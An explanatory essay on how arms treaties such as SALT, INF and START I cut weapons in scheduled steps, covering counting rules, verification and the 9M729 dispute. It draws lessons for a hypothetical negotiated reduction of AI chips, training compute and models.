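# Phased Reduction Schedules in Arms Treaties as Templates for an AI Drawdown

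## Phased reductions in arms treaties and the idea of an AI drawdown

A phased reduction schedule in a treaty requires states to cut their weapons in steps, each with its own limit and deadline. Most experience with reduction deadlines comes from four treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF, signed in 1987), the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I, 1991) and its successor New START (2010) covered nuclear missiles, and the two START treaties also covered bombers. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990) covered tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear arms. An AI drawdown, which no state has agreed to, would be a negotiated, stepwise reduction of the computing hardware, model scale or deployed AI that states hold.

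### From caps to cuts

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A ballistic missile is a rocket that carries the warhead to its target. A launcher is what the missile is fired from, such as a concrete silo, a submarine tube or a heavy truck. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that can deliver nuclear bombs or missiles.

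Some of these objects are easier to count than others. A silo takes months or years to build and shows up in satellite photographs, while a warhead is hidden under the missile's nose cone. From about 1970, both superpowers also began putting several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, so the number of launchers no longer showed how many warheads there were. The *Interim Agreement* of 1972 and its 1979 successor still counted launchers because each side could see them.

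The first of the two, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze missile launchers for five years at the number already in service or under construction. Launchers on submarines could increase from 656 to 710 on the American side and from 740 to 950 on the Soviet side, provided the owner dismantled an older launcher for each new one. The Soviet total hardly changed as launchers moved from land to sea. In 1972 it was about 2,358, with an estimated 1,618 launchers on land and 740 at sea. The figures that the two governments agreed for November 1978 were 1,398 on land and 950 at sea, a total of 2,348.

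The 1979 SALT II treaty, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, would have gone a little further. It capped each side's launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Based on 1978 figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 of its 2,504, and the United States only 34 of its 2,284. The treaty never became binding, and START I superseded it in 1991, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) credits START I with the first significant reduction in both sides' strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons. When New START expired in February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential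 nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

### Why states cut in steps

The reasoning is older than any of these treaties. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks, which the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) reprints. Disarmament was to proceed in stages, each with a time limit. A new stage would begin only after a review had confirmed that states had carried out the previous one and that any extra inspection arrangements were ready. The statement also required balance, so that no state gained a military advantage at any stage. It concerned complete disarmament, which never happened, but the same conditions apply to a modest cut.

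Phased reductions let each side check the other's compliance before making further cuts. A government that has scrapped a tenth of its missiles when it discovers cheating has lost little and can stop, while one that scrapped half on the first day has no good remedy. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the historical record that states restrain themselves mostly because they fear that rivals will answer a violation in kind. A phased schedule suits that motive well because, until the last date, each side can respond to a violation by withholding a further cut.

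Destruction also takes time. For the first and smaller batch of cuts, SALT II allowed three months to get rid of surplus heavy bombers, four for ICBM launchers and six for submarine launchers. It allowed a year for the second batch.

The order of the cuts matters as well as the end point, because a schedule can leave one side weaker partway through even if the final numbers are fair. Suppose one side keeps most of its warheads on land and the other keeps most of them at sea. If both cut land-based missiles first, the side that relies on them will be the weaker of the two until submarine-based missiles are cut too.

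Phased reductions have two drawbacks: a long schedule gives every later government a chance to stop halfway, and each round of inspection reveals sensitive information. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can also show an adversary where to strike. A 1962 American proposal addressed this problem by having each state divide its territory into zones and open more of them to inspection as disarmament advanced, so that no state had to reveal everything while still heavily armed.

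### The parts of a schedule

That proposal, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) sets out in full, never became a treaty. It is still a useful example because it contains all five parts that a reduction schedule needs: a unit for counting, a baseline, a sequence of ceilings with dates, a procedure for removing items from the count, and a way to verify compliance.

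The unit in the 1962 plan was the individual weapon, sorted into ten categories such as tanks, submarines and other large warships, or combat aircraft above a given empty weight. Choosing a unit is seldom simple. SALT II needed one clause to exclude 177 half-dismantled American launchers and another to exclude 31 Soviet bombers that served as tankers, which the Soviet Union was to alter visibly so that they could not pass for bombers. It also needed a counting rule, which defines what counts as one unit and how many units an object counts as. Once a state had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted against the tighter limit on multiple-warhead launchers, whatever was inside it. This meant the two sides did not have to argue over each silo, but the count sometimes included weapons that were not there.

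The baseline is the stock from which reductions start. Under the 1962 plan, each state would declare its inventory as of an agreed date. A percentage cut is meaningless without a baseline, and a state that wants to hide part of its stock has its best chance in this declaration, before the first inspection.

The plan lowered the ceiling on each type of weapon by 10 percent of the starting number in each of the first three years, then halved it over the next three years, and left the remaining weapons to be eliminated in a third stage. A state that began with 1,000 tanks could hold no more than 900 after the first year, 800 after the second, 700 after the third and 350 after the sixth.

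In the first part of each year, states would put that year's share of weapons into depots under international supervision. In the second part, they would destroy the weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Later treaties also distinguish elimination, which makes an item permanently unusable by a prescribed and observable procedure, from conversion, which alters the item so that it no longer counts toward the treaty's limits. Without such a procedure, a party could meet its limit by storing its surplus weapons. SALT II prevented this by counting weapons in storage, in reserve or under repair until their owner had dismantled or destroyed them, or otherwise removed them from the count, by agreed methods.

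It is easy to verify that a state has destroyed a bomber but hard to establish that it has no others hidden. The 1962 plan gave both tasks to a new international organisation with its own inspectors. The SALT agreements relied instead on "national technical means", chiefly each side's own satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or conceal weapons from them.

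### Two ways to write the cuts

Most schedules take one of two mathematical forms. Let H(t) be the number of counted items that a state holds at time t. The first form is a descending series of ceilings:

H(t) ≤ C₁ from date t₁, H(t) ≤ C₂ from date t₂, and so on to H(t) ≤ Cₙ from date tₙ, where C₁ > C₂ > … > Cₙ.

The last number, Cₙ, is the final ceiling, and the earlier ones are interim ceilings. SALT II has this form, with C₁ = 2,400 and C₂ = 2,250. The 1962 plan does too, but each state had its own ceilings, calculated from its own baseline.

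The second form sets a pace of removal. Call the baseline H₀ and the final limit L, so that the state's excess is H₀ − L. By each date tₖ it must have removed at least a share fₖ of that excess:

R(tₖ) ≥ fₖ × (H₀ − L), where f₁ < f₂ < … < fₙ = 1.

R(t) is the number removed by time t. If the state acquires nothing new, it holds at most H₀ − fₖ × (H₀ − L) at each date. The CFE Treaty worked this way.

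In a hypothetical case, State A starts with 3,000 weapons and State B with 1,400, and both must come down to 1,000 in two steps. One schedule sets common ceilings of 2,000 and then 1,000. The other requires each state to remove half its excess over 1,000 by the first date and all of it by the second.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Common ceilings: most it may hold after the first date | 2,000 | 2,000 |
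| Common ceilings: most it may hold after the second date | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shares of excess: most it may hold after the first date | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Shares of excess: most it may hold after the second date | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under common ceilings, State B doesn't have to cut anything in the first period and could even build 600 more weapons. If each state must instead cut a share of its excess, both start reducing at once, in proportion to the total each has to cut. This is easier for State A's government to defend at home.

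The share form depends more on an accurate baseline, though. If State A declares only 2,600 of its 3,000 weapons, its excess on paper falls from 2,000 to 1,600 and its first instalment from 1,000 to 800. A fixed ceiling of 2,000 does not change with the declaration, although inspectors still have to find the 400 undeclared weapons. New production is also a problem for the share form, since a state could destroy old weapons on schedule while building replacements. The 1962 plan, which measured its cuts in percentages, dealt with this by allowing limited production and requiring the owner to destroy one additional weapon for every new one. A ceiling does not need this rule because it limits the total number of weapons.

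### What an AI drawdown could reduce

A drawdown could apply to chips, to the scale of training or to the models in use.

AI chips are specialised processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Companies install them in data centres, tens or hundreds of thousands at a time. Engineers call one arithmetic operation a FLOP. The NVIDIA H100, a 2022 chip that analysts often use as a reference point, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training.

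Training is the process that produces a model. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which at the start are more or less random. The chips run the model on a batch of text, images or other data, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The total amount of arithmetic measures the scale of the training run:

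training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of running time.

Ten thousand H100s working at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days come to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model takes chips and produces a file of weights. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it also takes chips, often the same ones. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular model answers millions of people all day.

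Because of these links, a cut in one place does not produce a matching cut in the others. With half the chips in the example, the same run is still possible but takes 200 days. A limit on training FLOP does not affect existing models, and it becomes less restrictive over time as better methods reduce the computation needed for the same capability. Deleting a model's weights does not remove the chips that could train a replacement, and deletion is hard to prove because anyone with access to the file can copy it.

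Of the three, hardware seems the easiest for an inspector to count. Lamberth and Scharre expect AI to be difficult to control because it is a general-purpose technology, still developing, and hard to verify, but they list restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to check an agreement. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, compares tracking training chips to tracking weapons-grade uranium. He also notes that the comparison is limited, because much of AI is easy to replicate once somebody has done the expensive work of inventing it, and because private companies lead the field, whereas governments own and secure nuclear weapons. Governments that signed missile treaties promised to destroy their own property, but in an AI drawdown they would mostly be making promises about property that belongs to others.

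The United States and China began to deal with each other on AI in 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported an agreement to hold talks. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported a shared position on how armed forces should use AI. Neither the planned talks nor the shared position commits anyone to give up chips or models, or to train on a smaller scale. For now, the material on AI reductions consists of draft agreements, research on verification and worked examples.

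## How the INF Treaty eliminated two classes of missile in three years

The INF Treaty was the only one of the four treaties to cut anything to zero. It banned two classes of American and Soviet ground-launched missile, intermediate-range (more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres) and shorter-range (500 to 1,000 kilometres). The ban covered ballistic missiles and cruise missiles (which fly like small pilotless aircraft), with either nuclear or conventional warheads. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal.

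In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to negotiate at the same time. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union did not agree to eliminate them all until July 1987, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which submitted the treaty to the Senate. Until then the two governments had been working towards a ceiling of 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) recounts. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and its deadlines ran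 from that date.

### Two timetables

The deadlines come from Articles IV and V of the treaty, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987).

| Time after entry into force | Intermediate-range missiles | Shorter-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| From the first day | No production or flight tests | No production, flight tests or other launches |
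| 90 days | | All deployed missiles and all launchers at elimination sites |
| 12 months | | All stored missiles at elimination sites |
| 18 months | | None left |
| 29 months | Interim ceilings, counted in warheads | |
| 36 months | None left | |

Each side had to meet four interim ceilings at month 29. Its deployed launchers could hold missiles with no more than 171 warheads in total, and its deployed missiles could carry no more than 180. Including those in storage or under repair, the limit was 200 warheads for all launchers and 200 for all missiles. An intermediate-range missile counted as deployed if it was inside a deployment area its owner had declared.

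The treaty set no numerical target before month 29. Article IV only required both sides to start reducing immediately and continue throughout each phase. The White House told the Senate that this would stop either side from leaving the work to the last few days, but a party that reduced slowly for two years would have been hard to accuse of a violation.

Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles but only 90 days to move the deployed ones, along with every launcher, to elimination sites, a step negotiators called a "corral". Missiles and launchers had to go to different sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart. The Soviet Union chose Saryozek in Kazakhstan for its missiles and Stankovo in Belarus for the launchers. The corral took the deployed missiles out of service more than a year before the destruction deadline. The early date mattered because the Soviet Union had 387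 shorter-range missiles deployed and the United States had none, so a slow start would have prolonged a Soviet advantage.

### Why the interim ceilings counted warheads

The two governments exchanged figures on their holdings as of 1 November 1987. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), the deployed intermediate-range missiles look almost balanced, with 470 on the Soviet side and 429 on the American. But 405 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s with three warheads each. The other 65 were older SS-4s, which carried one, as did every American missile. In warheads the totals were:

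Soviet Union: 405 × 3 + 65 × 1 = 1,280

United States: 429 × 1 = 429

The treaty limited each side to 180 warheads on deployed missiles by month 29. The Soviet Union could therefore keep 60 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, while the United States could keep 180 single-warhead missiles. A limit of 180 missiles would have let the Soviet Union keep 540 warheads on SS-20s, three times the American number. Based on the 1987 data, the Soviet Union had to remove about 86 percent of its deployed warheads from the count by month 29, and the United States about 58 percent.

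Launchers counted toward their ceilings by the number of warheads their missiles could carry. An American cruise-missile launcher held four missiles and counted as four warheads, while an SS-20 launcher held one missile and counted as three. The limit of 171 warheads therefore allowed 42 of the American launchers or 57 of the Soviet ones. Nobody had to inspect a missile to count its warheads, because each missile counted at the maximum for its type. START I later applied this attribution method to long-range weapons.

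In *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter describes the principle as reciprocity of results instead of reciprocity at each step, since the two sides made very different cuts to reach the same result. This also meant that the process could fail fairly safely at month 29. If the second phase had collapsed, each side would have been left with enough missiles to carry at most 200 warheads, and neither would have been far ahead.

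The treaty also required that, by month 29, ballistic missiles make up no larger a share of each side's intermediate-range stock than they had in November 1987. This limited only the United States, since all the listed Soviet types were ballistic. The American stock consisted of 247 Pershing IIs and 442 cruise missiles, so Pershing IIs could make up no more than about 36 percent of what remained, or 71 missiles out of 200. Without the rule, the United States could have met its ceiling by scrapping cruise missiles and keeping the much faster Pershing IIs.

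### Destroying a missile

The treaty's elimination protocol, which the Reagan Library (1987) reproduces, sets out a procedure for each type of missile. The country eliminating the missiles gave at least 30 days' notice of what it would destroy and where. It then moved them to the elimination site in complete military units, such as a Pershing II battery or an SS-20 regiment, so that inspectors could match what arrived against what had left a base. Before a missile reached the site, the country could remove its nuclear device and guidance parts.

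At the site, an inspector from the other side checked the type and number of items and, if necessary, looked inside the launch canisters, the sealed tubes that held SS-20s. Crews then burned or blew up the missile's stages, the sections of a rocket that fire one after another, and crushed the front section. They cut American cruise missiles in half lengthwise. Cuts through launchers and many other parts had to avoid the assembly joints, because pieces separated at a joint could be bolted back together. Crews removed the firing mechanism from each Pershing II launcher and cut the truck in two. They left the SS-20's much larger truck mostly whole, but removed its launch equipment and levelling supports and cut at least 78 centimetres off the end behind the rear axle.

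When the work was done, the leader of the inspection team and a representative of the owner confirmed it in writing. The owner had 48 hours to notify the other side of the change in its holdings.

For the first six months, each side could also eliminate up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them. This was quick, but from a distance it looked like a flight test, which the treaty banned. The protocol therefore removed most of what makes a test useful. The owner could launch only one missile at a time, with at least six hours between launches, and could collect no flight data except unencrypted signals needed for safety. It also could not use the missiles as targets for missile defence practice. An inspector identified each missile before launch. Each side could also disable up to 15 missiles and put them on display.

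The treaty let each side keep its nuclear devices and reuse them in other weapons. Its interim ceilings were set in warheads, but, as Richter points out, it had no provisions for counting or dismantling them. To return to forbidden levels, a party would have had to rebuild missiles and launchers, which it could not lawfully build or test.

By the deadline the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Much of the difference came from the shorter-range class, where the Soviet Union had declared 926 missiles and the United States 178.

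The United States and the Soviet Union had to eliminate their last missiles 15 days before the three-year deadline because of missiles owned by West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty. These were Pershing IAs, and the United States held their warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover them, but the United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. In August 1987 West Germany announced that it would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The final 15 days gave the United States time to take home and destroy the German missiles' reentry vehicles, the casings that protect a warhead on its way down. Richter considers the German announcement a condition of the whole agreement, although it was not legally binding.

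The treaty eliminated the missiles, but their targets remained under threat. In 1988 Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci told senators that nothing in the treaty prevented the Soviet Union from aiming its long-range missiles at Europe instead, though this would cause some disruption to its planning.

### Inspections during and after the cuts

Between 30 and 90 days after entry into force, each side could inspect the other's declared bases and support sites to check the baseline figures, with up to ten inspections running at once. Inspectors then had to attend the destruction of the missiles, which was the only type of inspection the treaty made compulsory. When a base closed, they had 60 days to confirm that it was empty.

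Each side could also make short-notice visits, but only to listed sites, whether active or former. It was allowed 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The visiting team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but did not have to name the site until it had landed. The host then had one hour to stop any missile from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. These rights ran until May 2001, ten years after the last missile was gone, because missiles could have been moved back into an empty base.

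The United States insisted on exempting missile factories from these visits to protect its own secrets. Inspectors instead watched the gates of two plants, the more important of which was the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. It had assembled both the SS-20 and the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover, and the first stages of the two looked alike from outside. Satellite photographs therefore could not show whether a missile leaving Votkinsk was legal.

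The treaty let the Soviet Union keep building the SS-25, which had one stage that resembled a stage of the SS-20, provided that no other stage did. Up to 30 American inspectors could permanently monitor the plant from outside. Vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20 could leave only through one gate, with one road and one railway line. The inspectors could weigh and measure those vehicles and use imaging equipment to see inside missile canisters. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a former Pershing plant in Magna, Utah.

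The Soviet Union could also have hidden SS-20s at SS-25 bases, which were closed to inspectors. Up to six times a year during the elimination period, the United States could name such a base, and the Soviet Union had to open the garage roofs and bring the missiles out within six hours so that satellites could see them.

### Checking zero and checking a number

A total ban is easier to verify than a ceiling because sighting a single missile can prove a breach. To prove a breach of a ceiling, inspectors or satellites must find more missiles than the treaty allows, without counting any twice.

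The plan that the two sides dropped in 1987 would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia, enough for 33 SS-20s. To prove a breach, the United States would have had to find a 34th missile and show that it was not one of the permitted 33 moved from another site, which is difficult with missiles that travel on trucks. The permitted missiles would also have needed bases, crews, spare parts and practice launches, all of which could have supported a hidden stock.

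Under a total ban, activity that supports a missile, such as flight testing, is also evidence of a violation. The White House argued that the United States would probably notice if the Soviet Union properly flight-tested a secretly built missile, and that Soviet commanders would have little confidence in an untested one. The treaty also treated an SS-20 canister as a missile unless its owner could prove it was empty. A false baseline declaration does less damage under a total ban too, because any missile found after the final deadline is illegal whether or not its owner declared it.

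None of this helps anyone find a missile that stays in a shed at an unlisted site. A small hidden stock may even be more useful under a ban, since the other side has nothing to counter it with. A limit of zero makes evidence easier to interpret once somebody has it, but only if they can recognise the banned object. The monitoring at Votkinsk shows how much work a single lookalike stage can cause.

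### The dispute over the 9M729

The treaty ended after a dispute over a new type of missile. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It later identified the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729, and said Russia had deployed several battalions of it. Russia at first denied the missile existed. After the United States released the name, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was under 480 kilometres.

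Inspectors could check an SS-20 against a list of lengths, diameters and weights, but the treaty's test for a new cruise missile was how far it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. That distance varies with altitude and flight path, and a cruise missile can turn in flight or end its flight before reaching its maximum range. The Congressional Research Service notes that observing one flight would probably not provide enough data to estimate that maximum. Analysts also need to know how much fuel the missile holds and what it weighs.

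The exemption for ships and aircraft made violations harder to prove. A state could lawfully test a sea-launched or air-launched missile on land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had used this rule to hide a violation. By his account, it flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal on its own. The accusation depended on showing that both flights used the same missile, and the United States did not publish its intelligence on this.

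If Russia had accepted that link, it would also have had to accept that every missile of that type was illegal, because the treaty banned a whole type if one missile of it was intermediate-range. Instead, the two sides argued about what the United States had seen. They met in the treaty's commission for compliance disputes in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the matter. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists and said the missile was longer than a permitted model because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials did not attend. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range and that Russia would have to destroy the missile.

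The inspection rights had expired in 2001, but they would not have settled the matter even if still in force, because they only allowed inspectors to look at missiles at listed sites and measure them from the outside. The case for zero therefore holds for things an inspector can recognise on sight. It is much weaker for a ban based on performance, such as a ban on a class of AI model defined by its abilities.

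The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests. As early as 1988, senators asked whether the Soviet Union could exempt a new version of the SS-20 from the treaty by testing it once beyond 5,500 kilometres. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators, confirmed that it could. The State Department later argued that the long flight would not exempt the missile if it used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads, but did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

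### The end of the treaty

The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing the Russian violation and the buildup of intermediate-range missiles by China, which had never been a party. The United States gave formal notice and suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its own the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

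Two years earlier, James Mattis, the incoming secretary of defence, had said that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. A cap on missile numbers might have allowed for a few battalions of a disputed missile, or let the two sides trade them for something else. Under a ban, the United States would accept only their destruction, and Russia could not agree to that without admitting that the missile was illegal.

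After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to station such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. In August 2025 its foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

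## How START I lowered warhead ceilings in three steps

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so it needed a series of ceilings and long rules on what counted toward them. It could not use the INF Treaty's simple test, under which any missile found after the deadline was illegal.

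### The ceilings

Article II, reproduced in NTI's *START I Treaty*, lowered the ceilings on three totals: delivery vehicles (deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers), the warheads attributed to all of these, and the warheads attributed to the missiles alone. The deadlines fell 36, 60 and 84 months after entry into force. The starting figures below come from *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an American government commentary that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online.

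| | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 | Ceiling at 36 months | Ceiling at 60 months | Ceiling at 84 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

Although the ceilings were the same for both sides, they required different cuts. To meet the first ceiling on missile warheads, the United States had to remove 160 warheads and the Soviet Union 1,366.

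The largest cuts came in the last phase. The ceiling on all warheads fell by 1,200 in the second phase and by 1,950 in the third, although both phases lasted two years. A party that withdrew after five of the seven years would have made only a little over half of its required warhead cuts.

Three further limits applied only from the end of the seventh year. Each side could have no more than 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union had, and no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. Each side's missiles were also limited to a total throw-weight of 3,600 metric tons, which is the weight they can send towards their targets. The mobile limit needed no interim steps because neither side had reached it. The throw-weight limit required a 46 percent cut from the Soviet Union and no cut from the United States.

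The heavy missile was the SS-18, which counted as ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 and had to cut them to 154. Article II would have let it leave all the cuts to the final year, but a side letter required cuts every year. In FAS's *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991), the chief Soviet negotiator promises to remove at least 22 deployed heavy missiles and their launchers every year until the force is within its limits. At 22 a year, removing the required 154 missiles would take seven years.

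The quota applied to each year separately, so if the Soviet Union destroyed 30 launchers in the first year, it still had to destroy 22 in the second. It also had to eliminate the silos rather than convert them, because it could later have turned a converted silo back into an SS-18 silo. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation* attributes the use of a letter to Soviet domestic politics. The letter's wording left some doubt about whether it was binding, so the Soviet foreign minister signed another letter confirming that it was.

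### How the treaty counted missiles

START I used "warhead" as a unit of account and "reentry vehicle" for the physical object on a missile. A memorandum attached to the treaty listed the number of warheads attributed to each existing type of missile, such as three for the American Minuteman III, eight for the Trident, one for the Soviet SS-25 and ten for the SS-18. A party could not test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than its listed number of warheads. A missile carrying fewer normally still counted at the full number.

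START I counted every deployed launcher as full, even if satellite photographs showed a silo to be empty. A new silo counted once its builders had dug the hole and poured the concrete, or 12 months after they broke ground, whichever came first. Submarine tubes counted from the day the submarine entered the water, and a bomber counted once its completed airframe left the assembly building.

For new types of missile, the attributed number was the largest number of reentry vehicles that the owner had tested on one. A release manoeuvre during a test counted even if nothing came off the missile. This still left a loophole, because a party could test a large missile with two reentry vehicles and later load it with eight. The treaty therefore set a minimum for most new types:

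minimum attribution = 40 percent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down.

A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each would count as at least four warheads, because 40 percent of its throw-weight is 440 kilograms and 440 ÷ 100 = 4.4. Modern missiles use about half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, according to FAS's commentary, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient.

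A party could also lower the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type by removing some of them, which negotiators called downloading. The treaty restricted downloading because of the risk of breakout, a fast return to forbidden levels by a party that leaves or breaks an agreement. Putting a warhead back on a missile is much quicker than building a new missile and silo.

Each side could subtract at most 1,250 removed warheads from its count at any one time. The United States could remove warheads from the Minuteman III and two other missile types. At most 500 of the removed warheads could come from the other two types, and at most four from any one missile of those types. If it removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one, though the other side had no way under the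 treaty to verify this. ICBMs of the same type could not share a base if they were attributed different numbers of warheads.

The Soviet Union had already used much of its allowance. In 1987 the two sides had agreed to count each Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile as seven warheads, but in 1990 Soviet officials said they had reduced the number on every missile to three. The treaty used the lower number and counted the difference of four warheads per missile against the 1,250-warhead allowance. With 224 missiles deployed in 1990, that came to 896 warheads.

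### The discount for bombers

The bomber rules undercounted warheads, unlike the missile rules, which tended to overcount them. A bomber armed only with nuclear bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on this rule at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, according to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*.

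An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry 16. The discount covered the first 150 such bombers on the American side and the first 180 on the Soviet side, and any others counted at the maximum load for their model. The 1990 data in Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* show the rule at work. The United States had 189 B-52s with cruise missiles, which counted as 1,968 warheads:

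150 × 10 + 39 × 12 = 1,968.

The discount could leave up to 150 × 10 = 1,500 American warheads and 180 × 8 = 1,440 Soviet ones uncounted. It took some bargaining to bring the two totals this close. Under terms that the two foreign ministers had accepted in May 1990, the Soviet Union would have had 210 discounted bombers with up to 12 missiles each, which could have left only 840 warheads uncounted.

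Bombers take hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defences, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. The discount gave both sides a reason to keep weapons on bombers instead of missiles. It also made the distinction between the two kinds of bomber very important. The United States had 95 B-1s, which carried no cruise missiles and counted as 95 warheads. As cruise-missile bombers, they would have counted as at least 950. But the United States had tested cruise missiles on the B-1, and the treaty put all bombers of a type in the higher-counting category unless the other side could tell them apart.

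American negotiators therefore agreed to keep a partition in each B-1's bomb bay that left too little room for a cruise missile, and to seal most of the attachment points under the aircraft by a process equivalent to welding. They told the Soviet negotiators that undoing this would take about 12 to 14 days per aircraft.

### A worked example

The following example applies START I's counting rules for the United States to an invented force. It assumes that the force's owner has not claimed a lower warhead count for downloading (removing warheads from missiles).

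| Part of the force | Real weapons | Attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ICBMs of a three-warhead type, fully loaded | 150 | 150 |
| 50 ICBMs of the same type, loaded with one warhead each | 50 | 150 |
| 20 empty silos for the same type, awaiting demolition | 0 | 60 |
| 50 submarine missiles of an eight-warhead type | 400 | 400 |
| 30 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 600 | 300 |
| 40 bombers with 16 bombs each | 640 | 40 |
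| Total | 1,840 | 1,100 |

Suppose the next ceiling is 1,000. The owner can demolish the 20 empty silos, which takes 60 off the count, and 14 silos whose missiles carry one warhead each, which takes off another 42. That leaves 998 attributed warheads, within the limit. The accountable total has fallen by about 9 percent, but the owner has given up only 14 of its 1,840 weapons.

START I's counting rules allowed the United States to keep far more weapons than the treaty counted. Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* describes an American force of 8,556 weapons that would have met the treaty's final ceilings. Its 208 bombers carried 3,700 weapons but would have counted as only 1,045. With the 4,856 warheads on its missiles, the accountable total was 5,901. This force was close to the largest possible under the 6,000 ceiling, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms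 Reductions Roll On* (1996) puts at about 9,000 weapons.

Both governments knew that the count was wrong but accepted it, because satellite images could show launchers but not warheads. With a fixed number for each type, either side could work out the other's total by counting launchers and multiplying. Counting real warheads would have required inspectors to look under the nose cones of a large sample of missiles, a method that New START later adopted. The errors were also tolerable, because the number attributed to a missile was the most it could lawfully carry, which gave the other side a safe estimate, and both sides had about the same number of bomber weapons hidden by the count. Negotiators could make the same bargain for AI models by giving every copy of a model one fixed rating.

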